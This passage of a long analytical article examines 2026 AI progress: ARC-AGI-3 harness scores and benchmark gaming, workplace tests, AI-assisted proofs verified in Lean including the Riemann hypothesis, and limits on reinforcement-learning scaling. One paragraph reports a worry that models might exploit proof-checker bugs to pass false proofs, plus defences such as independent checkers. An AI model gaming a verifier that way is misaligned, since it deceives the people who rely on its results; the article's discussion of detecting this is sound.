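ARC Prize then added a second harness, the Provider Adapter, which uses the memory features each developer designed for its own models. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize reports Astra's scores on the semi-private games, which developers can't see in advance.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
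|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The effort setting hardly mattered with the Provider Adapter but mattered a great deal with the Standard harness, probably because the model had to reconstruct its understanding so often there. Oddly, Astra did better in the Standard harness with no reasoning effort than with low effort, possibly because a model without private reasoning does more of its thinking in its visible reply, which the harness keeps.

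Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that these scores come from different harnesses and admits that TNW's launch coverage made the same mistake. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol scored 7.8%.

Some critics also suspected OpenAI of choosing its best runs. According to Live Science, a draft of the launch announcement gave Astra's score as 98.6%, but the published version gave 99.9%. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy saw the shifting figures as a sign of "benchmaxxing", the practice of rerunning a test under slightly different conditions to find the highest score. ARC Prize's table lists both figures, one at maximum effort and the other at high effort, so OpenAI may simply have switched to the better one. The change makes little difference when every score is above 96%.

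The choice of harness matters more. The Standard harness is better for comparing companies' models under the same conditions. But the people in ARC Prize's tests could remember their thinking from earlier moves, so the Provider Adapter makes the comparison with people fairer. ARC Prize now reports both scores, though it still believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness. Even on that harness, Astra's score was about 125 times the best score in March, so the rise doesn't depend on OpenAI's settings.

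With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median player on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected AI to need far more exploration than people even when it solved a game. In April, *ARC-AGI-3* described machines capable of highly efficient adaptation and major innovation as "well outside our reach". That was out of date within five months, at least for adapting to small games. ARC Prize does not call Astra an AGI, because the games have fixed rules and goals, unlike much of the real world. Astra's best run cost about $340 per game, compared with about $13 for each game a human tester attempted.

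### Did the models practice on similar puzzles?

A developer could raise a model's score by training it on thousands of similar games. *ARC-AGI-3* suggests that something like this happened with the first two versions of the benchmark, intentionally or not. A developer can have a model invent new puzzles and solve them, use a program to check the solutions, and train the model on the reasoning that succeeded. Repeating this millions of times could cover so much of the range of possible puzzles that few test puzzles would be unfamiliar.

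ARC Prize found that Google's Gemini 3, in its reasoning, referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colors ARC-AGI uses. The model had received the grids as numbers, with no mention of ARC-AGI or colors. Its training must have included a good deal of ARC-AGI material, though this doesn't show that Google set out to improve the model's score.

Only 25 of the 135 games in ARC-AGI-3 are public, and the private ones mostly use different mechanics. ARC Prize also checks that the games differ from one another. Two games are probably too similar if one program can solve both and is less than half as long as two separate solutions combined. These precautions make it unlikely that a model can do well by memorizing games or copying strategies from the public ones. But developers could still train a model on other wordless grid games, rewarding it for exploring, discovering rules and recovering from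 mistakes.

Anthropic developed Claude Opus 5 after the ARC-AGI-3 format was public, which raised the question of whether the model's gains on that benchmark would carry over to unfamiliar games. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes results from Witness, a private set of puzzle games made by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 improved much less over Opus 4.8 on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making a move, but scored below Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning said this pattern fits training on games of the same type.

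Greg Kamradt, who runs ARC Prize, replied that one bad result could be an isolated setback. Opus 4.8 also beat Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games, despite a far lower total score. Ning later agreed that Opus 5 had improved on Witness overall, though by much less than on ARC-AGI-3. Targeted practice would explain this difference well, but nobody outside Anthropic knows whether it happened.

The scores would still be meaningful after such practice, because a model has to discover the rules of each private game to win it. If it learned to do this from thousands of other games, it has a skill that transfers to new games, though perhaps not to a new job. OpenAI also cites evidence from outside the benchmark. Before Astra, Sol had beaten a daily challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, a commercial game released after Sol's training data ended. But the game is a sequel, so Sol's training data probably included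 plenty about similar games.

Test designers can limit targeted practice by keeping the format secret. Epoch AI's *Mystery Game Puzzles* consists of 100 positions from a variant of a well-known game, and Epoch doesn't disclose which game. Developers can't easily build practice material for a game they can't identify. But the model only has to choose the best next move, so the test doesn't show whether the model can learn an unfamiliar game by playing it.

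The cleanest test would use a new kind of task and models whose training ended before anyone published its format. The March scores on ARC-AGI-3 came closest, and all were 0.5% or lower. The Standard harness probably lowered them somewhat, but even tripled, they would be at most 1.5%. Later models have scored far higher, but they could have benefited from the format being public.

### Workplace tests

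If Astra's success with unfamiliar games reflects a broad improvement in learning, one might expect it to do better at ordinary work too, but the results are mixed. OpenAI reported no result for Astra on GDPval, its collection of economically valuable tasks from 44 occupations (EconoTimes, *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%*, 2026). Artificial Analysis (2026) ran its own version, GDPval-AA, and found that Astra scored about 45 Elo points below its predecessor, Sol.

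Elo ratings turn head-to-head comparisons into a score. On the usual scale, a 45-point deficit means that Astra would win about 44% of comparisons with Sol. Astra also averaged 24 turns per task, compared with Sol's 45. It may have stopped too early rather than lacked the ability, but a client would still receive a disappointing report.

On AA-Briefcase, which simulates projects lasting several weeks with thousands of source files, Astra scored about 90 points higher than Sol, so it would beat Sol about 63% of the time. Its analysis was better, but it presented its work less well. Live Science also reports lower scores on customer support, scientific programming in Python and reasoning across long documents.

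Whether a program can check a task doesn't fully explain these results. Astra scored 19 points higher than Sol on Terminal-Bench, where programs check what an agent has done on a computer. But it scored 4 points lower on DeepSWE, another programming test, and its analysis improved on AA-Briefcase, even though that work is hard to check. The training may have covered these tasks unevenly, or Astra may have done worse on some of them because it does less work per task.

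A combined score depends on which tests it includes, so it can't settle whether the gains carry over. Live Science reported that Astra and Sol both scored 61 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which suggested no overall progress. Artificial Analysis then revised the index, replacing Terminal-Bench with a newer version and adding a test of business workflows. Astra did much better than Sol on both tests, and scored 53 on the revised index to Sol's 47. Either version of the index can be a reasonable summary of ability, but a difference of a few points isn't enough to show whether a model has become more general.

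OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026 and says many of these weaknesses have shrunk. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports a gain of 6.2 percentage points over GPT-6 Astra on GDPval v2, an internal successor to GDPval. On Agents' Last Exam, which tests multi-step professional work, it reports a gain of 5.2 points at less than a third of the cost, and a score 5.5 points above that of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. But IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) notes that OpenAI's score covered all 122 tasks and Anthropic's only 113, so the comparison isn't exact.

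OpenAI says it trained the new model to produce clearer slides, spreadsheets and documents that follow the conventions of fields such as law and accounting. It also says the model's documents "read less like AI" and contain less filler than the older model's. GPT-6 Astra could already learn an unfamiliar game in fewer moves than the median player, but this didn't teach it what accountants consider a good spreadsheet. OpenAI had to train for that separately, as Patel's view would predict. However, OpenAI hasn't published how many new environments this took, so outsiders can't tell whether its models are starting to learn such conventions with less help.

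## What the results in mathematics show

Language models have advanced further in mathematics than in any other subject. In 2021 OpenAI researchers were delighted with a model that scored 55% on grade-school problems, according to Mint. Children aged nine to 12 scored 60%. By the end of 2026, AI systems had helped prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, including the Riemann hypothesis. These results are strong evidence that models can produce something new, but their implications for work outside mathematics are less clear.

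### From contest problems to open problems

The early tests used contest problems, which are hard but have known answers. According to a timeline from the Lean FRO, a Google DeepMind system reached silver-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024. Models reached gold-medal level in 2025.

FrontierMath then became the hardest test with checkable answers. When Epoch AI launched the benchmark's most difficult tier, Tier 4, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the problems. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems, then solved the last one that no AI had managed, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*. Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. The set had been corrected because Epoch AI's June update addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems.

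Benchmark problems have known answers, which could have leaked into a model's training data. Open problems avoid this difficulty. On 20 May 2026, OpenAI's *Milestone* page announced that a model had disproved a conjecture about the 80-year-old unit distance problem, which asks how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* describes this as the first time a language model had resolved a somewhat famous problem.

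On 8 September OpenAI announced a much more prestigious result about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Its internal model proved that the equations sometimes "blow up", giving a fluid infinite speed at some point. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes the result as blow-up "with forcing", meaning that an outside force acts on the fluid. OpenAI backed the proof with code in the proof language Lean.

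The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI took up the problem after learning which method he and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, were using on a related one. OpenAI denied this, Scientific American reported. Buckmaster and Alpöge had themselves built on a program that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa started, according to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026). On 20 November they announced a stronger result than OpenAI's.

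OpenAI released 722 manuscripts at once on 6 October. One contained a solution to the Unique Games Conjecture, a problem in theoretical computer science that Dana Moshkovitz had worked on for more than a decade. When she suggested in August that AI might solve it one day, a colleague thought she was joking. Fewer than half of the manuscripts came with any Lean code, and three of those without it have since been retracted because of a sign error.

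In November Anthropic and OpenAI separately claimed to have proved that two classes of polynomials, VP and VNP, are different. VP contains polynomials that a computer can calculate with relatively few additions and multiplications, such as the determinant of a grid of numbers (ad − bc for a two-by-two grid). The standard example from VNP is the permanent, which adds every product instead of subtracting some (ad + bc). Leslie Valiant conjectured in 1979 that large permanents cannot be calculated with comparably few operations. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that both companies published Lean proofs on 23 November, but that Anthropic acknowledged in its paper that only AI readers had judged whether its formal statements matched the claims.

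### What a proof assistant checks

In Lean, a proof assistant, the user writes a statement and its proof in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms or earlier results. Mathlib, Lean's shared library, contains nearly 300,000 theorems that a new proof can cite.

Formal proofs used to take people years to write. Hales says the one for the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. In 2026 Claude formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, working largely autonomously according to Anthropic. Andrew Wiles had published a proof in 1995, so Claude was translating known mathematics, but the task is still close to Gary Marcus's test of converting proofs into symbolic form.

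The kernel cannot check whether a formal statement matches what its author meant. In *…and the proof is checked in Lean*, a 2026 post on his Xena blog, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London gives a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem. The real theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is at least 3. Buzzard's version allows zero, which makes it false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

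People would notice that mistake because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. If the author required n to be both above 2 and below 2, no number would meet the condition, and Lean would accept a very short proof that had nothing to do with Fermat's Last Theorem.

Checking the statement can itself take a lot of work. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. About 5,600 lines of definitions determine what the theorem's statement means, and in November Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the hardest of them. He also found that for about 38 of the 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper contains a claimed proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture,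 open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but a news report that such a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily mislead readers.

A bug in the kernel could also let through a false proof. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that powerful AI models became good at finding such bugs in 2026, and people began to worry that a model might exploit one when it couldn't find a real proof. He had not seen any model try this unless someone asked it to. The usual precaution is to run a proof through several independently written checkers, which are unlikely to share a bug. Breitner went further and wrote con-leche, a checker that comes with a proof that it can't accept a false proof, assuming ordinary set theory is consistent.

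### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann zeta function starts as a sum:

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

The sum is finite when the real part of the complex number s is greater than 1, and Bernhard Riemann extended the function to every other complex number except 1. It equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. In 1859 Riemann conjectured that all its other zeros have a real part of 1/2, which would put them on a single line.

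The positions of the zeros determine how accurately mathematicians can estimate the number of primes. A standard formula estimates that there are about 78,628 primes below a million, and the true number is 78,498. If the hypothesis holds, the error for primes below x grows roughly no faster than the square root of x, which is 1,000 when x is a million.

By August 2026, mathematicians had proved only that at least 41.6% of these zeros lie on the line. An unreleased version of Claude raised the figure to 67.2%, according to Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem*. Anthropic did not expect the same techniques to prove the full hypothesis. OpenAI's October release included a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement that the zeros stay at least a fixed distance from the edges of the strip where they can occur.

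Alpöge started his own work in earnest that same day, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026). He chose the general direction, and Claude proposed and developed arguments. The main breakthrough came on 15 November, and a day later they had extended the proof to a wider family of functions called Dirichlet L-functions. Alpöge credits Claude in particular with the idea of setting the length of a chain of "theta lifts" (an existing number theory tool) to the square root of a quantity X. IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) notes that he also admits to limited mastery of some of the mathematics. He wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

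On 20 November he published a four-page note and 17,374,215 lines of Lean in 175,187 files. A day later the maintainers of Lean and its library, Mathlib, certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They used four questions that Buzzard had published eight days before Alpöge's announcement.

| Question | Answer for the Riemann proof |
|---|---|
| Does the formal statement say what mathematicians mean? | Yes. It is Mathlib's own definition, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted. |
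| Does the code compile? | Yes. Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof. |
| Does the code prove that statement? | Yes. Two independent programs compared Alpöge's theorem with Mathlib's definition. |
| Is the proof valid? | Yes. Lean's kernel, con-leche and several other checkers accepted it. |

The first answer is unusually secure because the statement is one line long and Alpöge did not write it. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had reported it more than a year earlier in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit this proof. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, confirmed that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, which rules out its assuming what it sets out to prove. Andrew Sutherland, of MIT, ran his checks with Anthropic's Claude Code, but the checkers are ordinary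 programs that others can run. Michael Rubinstein at the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors.

Checking the proof took a day, but understanding it will take much longer. Claude's explanation in ordinary language ran to more than 250,000 pages, and Alpöge decided not to publish it because he considered it unreadable "slop". Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* quotes Buzzard as saying that "we just don't know what the proof is".

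Others soon shortened the code, though accounts differ on who did it and by how much. VentureBeat and Mowshowitz both describe a version of about 76,000 lines, but VentureBeat credits it to Luke Sernau and collaborators, and Mowshowitz to Anthropic, using Claude. They could both be right, since McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, describes Sernau as working at Anthropic. McBurnett gives the length as about 300,000 lines, but he may be describing an earlier version. VentureBeat says the 76,000-line version passed several independent checks.

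Hours after Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford released a 940-page claimed proof by Alessandro Masullo, written without AI. About ninety people and their coding agents translated it into Lean. According to McBurnett, they found 293 statements that were false as printed and showed that the argument depended on a step equivalent to the hypothesis itself.

The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, has not decided whether to award the prize. Its president, Martin Bridson, said the rules date from before AI (Forshaw, 2026, *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*). The rules require publication in a suitable outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, so the institute's indecision is not evidence that it has found a fault in the proof.

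### What the proofs show about originality

Claude's training data can't have included a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, because nobody had one. This sets the result apart from a high score on a benchmark, where a model may have practiced on similar problems. The dispute over pass@k also matters less here, because although the base model might have been able to take many of the individual steps, it could hardly have produced the whole argument in any practical number of attempts.

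Lean can't account for the achievement either. It rejects invalid steps, but there are endless valid steps that don't help, and Lean doesn't identify the ones that do. Either Claude or Alpöge had to find those, and according to Alpöge, Claude increasingly did so.

It is still unclear how original the approach is. In March the mathematician Terence Tao said that a proof would probably need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between existing areas. If he was right, Claude and Alpöge have found one or the other. Jonathan Keating of Oxford found many familiar ideas in OpenAI's quasi-Riemann proof, which combined things that people had "toyed with". But at first glance he thought the Riemann proof used "completely different ingredients". His Oxford colleague James Maynard said it was too early to tell how much of it was new theory rather than existing techniques.

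Even a proof that used only existing techniques would show considerable originality, since generations of mathematicians knew many of those techniques and did not find the proof. But mathematicians also build theories, which means inventing concepts that make hard problems easier. None of the results so far clearly shows a model doing this. The shorter versions of the Riemann proof should help to settle whether a model has done so, because people can study them for new concepts.

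### Is mathematics a special case?

Exact checking makes long arguments possible. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and a model gets each one right 99% of the time. Without a checker, the chance that every step is right is 0.99^1,000, or about 1 in 23,000. If a program catches each mistake immediately and the model tries again, it needs only about 1,010 tries to complete all 1,000 steps. A company's five-year plan may also depend on many steps, but nobody can check each one before taking the next, so a model that is superb at long proofs could still be poor at long plans.

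Mathematics is also highly grindable, in Patel's sense, because a failed proof wastes only computing time. It also has a supply of precisely stated problems that people already agree are worth solving. Few jobs do. A manager, for example, often has to work out what the problem is before anyone can try to solve it.

People directed much of the work in these projects, too. Alpöge steered the work on the Riemann hypothesis, and researchers had already found a promising approach to the fluid equations. The August result is a partial exception, because Claude found a worthwhile related question that it could answer, though a person had chosen the area. According to Anthropic, it had asked Claude to work on the Riemann hypothesis, and the new bound on the zeros was an unintended byproduct that Claude then offered to write up as a paper.

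In the Riemann project, Claude produced a proof that passed every check, but its collaborator thought the accompanying explanation unfit to publish. McBurnett reports that Tao considers AI's record at mathematical exposition "decidedly mixed", because it dwells on trivial points and hurries past interesting ones. This difference is to be expected if success depends on exact checking, since no program can score an explanation as reliably as Lean can check a proof. However, within days Rubinstein had directed several AI models in writing a 265-page account of the proof, so models can evidently explain more of it when a person tells them what readers need.

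Theoretical physics involves similar long calculations, but Lean can't determine whether a theory describes nature. Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, a physicist on OpenAI's reasoning team, used about 400 million tokens of work with GPT-6 Astra to develop a proposed quantum theory of gravity. In late November, VentureBeat described the theory as unverified and actively contested. If physicists come to accept work like this, it will be evidence that the ability extends beyond fields with exact checking. It would still be little evidence that a model can plan a wedding, to use Understanding AI's example.

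The results in mathematics are therefore evidence against the claim that models can only repeat what they have read, but they are much weaker evidence that models can do most jobs.

### How much of this is due to reinforcement learning

RL could plausibly explain much of the progress, because mathematics suits automatic checking and companies have used it in training, as Mint notes. DeepMind's AlphaProof is the best-documented example, but it was built for formal mathematics, unlike Claude, which is a general model.

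The companies have published much less about the systems behind the results of 2026. OpenAI attributes the Navier-Stokes proof to an internal model. Alpöge's announcement did not say which version of Claude he used, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*. Forshaw reports that it was unreleased. Outsiders can download the Riemann proof and check every line, but the proof doesn't show whether Anthropic trained the model on Lean proofs, how much RL it used or how the model would have done without RL.

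A system can write millions of lines simply by running for a long time, so the size of the proof doesn't show how much RL contributed. Better pretraining, more inference compute and Alpöge's guidance could each explain part of the success. To isolate the effect of RL, Anthropic could give versions of the model with different amounts of RL the same problem, initial guidance and computing time, and publish how far each one got.

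## How much progress reinforcement learning explains and how far it scales

Like the Riemann proof, other results have several possible causes. Since 2024, language models have improved through better pretraining, more reinforcement learning, more inference compute and better harnesses, and developers usually change several of these at once. It matters which contributed most, because each has its own costs and limits.

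### Separating the causes

Even complete data wouldn't always give a single answer for how much of a gain comes from RL, because the effects of RL and inference compute depend on each other. Suppose a base model solves 10% of a set of problems when it writes short answers and 15% when it writes long ones. After RL, it solves 25% with short answers and 60% with long ones. If we count RL first, it accounts for 15 of the 50 points gained, and longer answers account for 35. If we count longer answers first, they account for only 5 points, and RL accounts for 45. Both calculations are correct, because 30 of the 50 points appear only when RL and longer answers are combined.

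In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord attributes most of the gains to inference. By the first calculation, this could be true even if a model without RL would have wasted the extra tokens. The distinction matters mainly for cost, because a company pays for a training run once but pays for longer answers every time somebody asks a question.

The harness complicates things further, since two memory settings alone nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games.

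GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released earlier the same year, according to Epoch AI estimates cited in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. More pretraining compute therefore can't explain GPT-5's improvement, though better data or methods might. The article gives two reasons for the pause in scaling pretraining. Continuing the trend of earlier GPT models would have occupied around half of OpenAI's GPUs for three months, and researchers had found more efficient ways to turn computing power into performance, including reinforcement learning.

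### What perplexity measures

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a measure of pretraining alone. *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports the log-perplexity of OpenAI's base models on some of the company's own code, which it had kept out of their training data. Log-perplexity is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the actual next token, so better predictions lower it. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 40% would have a log-perplexity of −ln 0.4, or about 0.92.

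| Base model | Log-perplexity | Equivalent probability per token | Ability that Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Productive use of chain of thought |
| A recent model | 0.76 | 47% | New results on open mathematical problems |
| Future models | 0.68–0.70 | about 50% | Unknown |

(The probabilities assume natural logarithms, which are the usual convention.)

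Chain of thought greatly increases what a model can do but doesn't lower perplexity, and Pachocki lists this as a weakness of the measure. The same property makes perplexity useful for working out what caused an improvement. If models improve a great deal while perplexity barely changes, most of the improvement must have come from something other than pretraining.

Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, finds such a period in OpenAI's graph, where GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4 had almost three years earlier. He concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training (all training after pretraining) and the shift to reasoning models. The jump in AIME scores from GPT-4o to o1 happened in those years.

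The flat stretch may be partly an illusion, however. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the software that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz notes a concern that the graph may not correct for this. Suppose the new tokenizer splits the same code into 10% fewer tokens. Each token then contains more text and is harder to predict, so a model as good as GPT-4 would score about 1.01 instead of 0.91. A later model that scored 0.91 would therefore be better than GPT-4, but the graph would show no improvement. Toby Ord also suspects that the shape of the graph is an artifact of measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts it.

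Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3, and Pachocki credits that improvement with the recent breakthroughs in mathematics. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for more than a year, and he says the groundbreaking results started when it switched to the base model that scored 0.76. If so, RL on the earlier base models had not been enough. But he doesn't say whether the RL also changed. Mowshowitz also objects that almost everything about these models keeps improving, so one improvement needn't have caused another that happened at the same time.

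Most plausibly, RL and longer thinking produced most of the progress from late 2024 to late 2025, and better pretraining has contributed a large part of it since then. None of these figures separates the effect of RL from that of inference compute.

### One bit per attempt

RL made its early gains with little computing power. DeepSeek used about 100,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one GPU running for one hour) on RL for R1-Zero, or 3.75% of what pretraining took, according to Khatri, Madaan and colleagues in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025). Ord argues in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) that this efficiency can't last, because RL provides so little information for the computation it uses.

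A bit is the information that someone gains by learning how a fair coin landed. A pass-or-fail reward has two outcomes, so it can't provide more than one bit, however long the attempt was. It provides less if the result was predictable. For a model that succeeds with probability p, the average information per attempt is:

information = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

At a 50% success rate, the result of an attempt provides an average of 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 bit of information. At 1%, it provides 0.066 + 0.014, or about 0.08 bits, because failure is already expected.

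| Success rate | Bits per attempt | Bits per million tokens, with attempts of 10,000 tokens | Bits per million tokens, with attempts of 1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 100 | 1 |
| 20% | 0.72 | 72 | 0.72 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 8 | 0.08 |
| 99% | 0.08 | 8 | 0.08 |

The last row applies to a company that wants to raise the reliability of a model in its product from 99% to 99.9%. The company has to train the model on tasks where it nearly always succeeds, and most of those attempts provide almost no information.

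In pretraining, by contrast, the model learns from every token. Picking one token out of a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits, but most text is fairly predictable, so Ord estimates that a token provides about 3 bits for most of the training. That is 3 million bits per million tokens, or 3 million times as much as RL provides when each attempt takes a million tokens and half of them succeed. Even at 1.1 bits per token, which is equivalent to a log-perplexity of 0.76, pretraining on code like OpenAI's would still provide over a million times as much.

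The gap also grows as tasks get longer. Ord cites the writer Steve Newman, who points out that a model being trained to run month-long projects would get only one bit of information from each.

RL has worked despite this, and Ord argues that this is because it teaches narrow skills in depth. DeepMind hoped that its Atari agents would apply what they learned in one game to others, but training on one game usually made it harder to learn another. Pretraining covers thousands of subjects that nobody chose, which is why users kept discovering abilities in GPT-3 and GPT-4 that OpenAI hadn't known about. Ord predicts fewer such surprises as developers rely more on RL.

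The evidence on transfer supports a weaker version of this. RL on mathematics also improved Qwen3-14B's performance in other subjects, though mostly by less than in mathematics, so modern RL isn't as narrow as the Atari agents were.

### Do more bits mean more learning?

Ord says that his figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and that his argument may matter much less than it first appears to. Teams can get more from RL by keeping only questions the model gets right 20 to 80% of the time. These provide at least 0.72 bits per attempt, about nine times as much as questions it gets right 1% of the time. A curriculum that introduces harder questions as the model improves can maintain this rate, but it can't raise the limit of one bit per attempt or make long attempts shorter.

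Denser rewards can raise the limit. Partial credit is one example, although Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from even a very finely graded score. Feedback in words can contain more information. In *The Future of AI Learning Environments*, Siegel and Hendryx describe experiments at Scale AI in which a teacher model gives hints to a model learning software engineering. An agent may make thousands of changes to a program without passing the tests, but a hint about where to look makes a first success much more likely. Self-distillation provides even denser feedback, on every token.

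Developers can also avoid training on very long attempts. In the Interconnects essay *What comes next with reinforcement learning*, Nathan Lambert discusses OpenAI's Deep Research, an agent that can use millions of tokens on one query. OpenAI said it had trained the agent on tasks that required a browser and Python. Lambert infers that RL made the model more reliable at individual steps, which prompting and longer running times then combined into a long project. If a step takes 10,000 tokens, RL on the steps provides up to 100 times as much information per token as RL on a million-token project. However, training on steps may not teach the model which steps to take. Lambert is mildly pessimistic about training on whole projects that take hours or days to judge.

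The most important reply is that some bits improve a model far more than others. R1-Zero's training used about 5.3 million answers, and each correctness reward carried at most one bit, so the rewards contained at most 5.3 million bits. Pretraining had provided about 44 trillion bits, at 3 bits per token, which is more than 8 million times as much. Yet the rewards were enough to raise R1-Zero's AIME score steeply.

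This is less mysterious if RL mostly selects among abilities the model already has. Picking one strategy out of 1,000 takes only 10 bits, and a good strategy, such as checking each result, can help with every problem. Many of the bits learned in pretraining describe details like the exact wording of a careless online comment. Hacker News commenter bogtog adds that one bit can slightly strengthen many small decisions across an attempt, and that over many tasks these changes may add up to habits that generalize.

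The argument therefore mainly gives reason to doubt that pass-or-fail rewards could teach a model a large body of new knowledge, such as the case law of an unfamiliar country. A model would need to read those cases, either in pretraining or while working on a task. The argument doesn't show that RL is a poor way to improve reasoning.

### An S-shaped curve

Information theory gives limits, but it doesn't predict how much a model will actually improve. Khatri and colleagues tried to measure this with experiments that used more than 400,000 GPU-hours in total. In most of them, they trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematical problems. They held back 1,000 problems, and after every 100 training steps they sampled 16 answers to each and calculated the average pass rate. The results followed an S-shaped curve:

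R = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

Here R is the pass rate after RL compute C, R₀ is the starting pass rate, and A is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B determines how steep the curve is. The model and the training data stay fixed.

Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a long run and used it to predict the rest, up to 100,000 GPU-hours. The run followed the prediction closely.

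Some changes to the method raised the ceiling, while others mainly made training approach it faster. Using more precise numbers in the model's last layer had one of the largest effects on the ceiling, raising the estimate from 52% to 61%. The precision matters because one set of GPUs generates answers and another updates the model, and small rounding differences make the two calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token. GRPO's update depends on a ratio of such probabilities, so these differences distort the update. The choice of training objective and the number of answers per update also affected the ceiling. The order of the questions and the way of scaling the advantages mostly affected the speed.

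A larger model helped even more. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, a 2024 survey later updated with these results, reports that a much larger model outperformed the 8-billion-parameter model using a sixth of the RL compute. Longer chains of thought also raised the performance ceiling, although progress was slower at first.

Suppose a model's pass rate starts at 21% and has a ceiling of 61%, with C_mid at 2,000 GPU-hours and B equal to 1. With 20,000 GPU-hours, the model is near its ceiling, with a pass rate of 0.21 + 0.40 ÷ (1 + 0.1), or 57.4%.

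| RL compute (GPU-hours) | Pass rate | Gain from the last tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 24.6% | – |
| 2,000 | 41.0% | 16.4 points |
| 20,000 | 57.4% | 16.4 points |
| 200,000 | 60.6% | 3.2 points |
| 2,000,000 | 61.0% | 0.4 points |

The last step takes 1.8 million GPU-hours and gains less than half a point. Raising the ceiling by 9 points, as using more precise numbers did, would gain almost 9 points at 200,000 GPU-hours without more computation. Someone who saw only the middle of the table might conclude that every tenfold increase in computation adds 16 points. Amodei's observation that contest results rise log-linearly with RL could therefore be accurate even if the trend does not continue.

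These ceilings aren't limits on RL in general. A pass rate can't exceed 100%, so any such curve has to flatten, even if the model is still getting better at problems harder than those on the test. Khatri and colleagues also trained repeatedly on the same questions, while a developer can add new ones. They found that more computation alone eventually stops helping a given model with given data, and that further gains then require improving the model, the data or the method.

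### Training more or thinking longer

OpenAI's published charts for its o-series models, o1 and its successors, show scores rising with both RL compute and inference compute. From these charts, Ord estimates in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that it typically takes 10,000 times as much RL compute to match the gain from 100 times as much inference compute. A tenfold increase in RL compute is then worth about as much as a threefold increase in inference compute.

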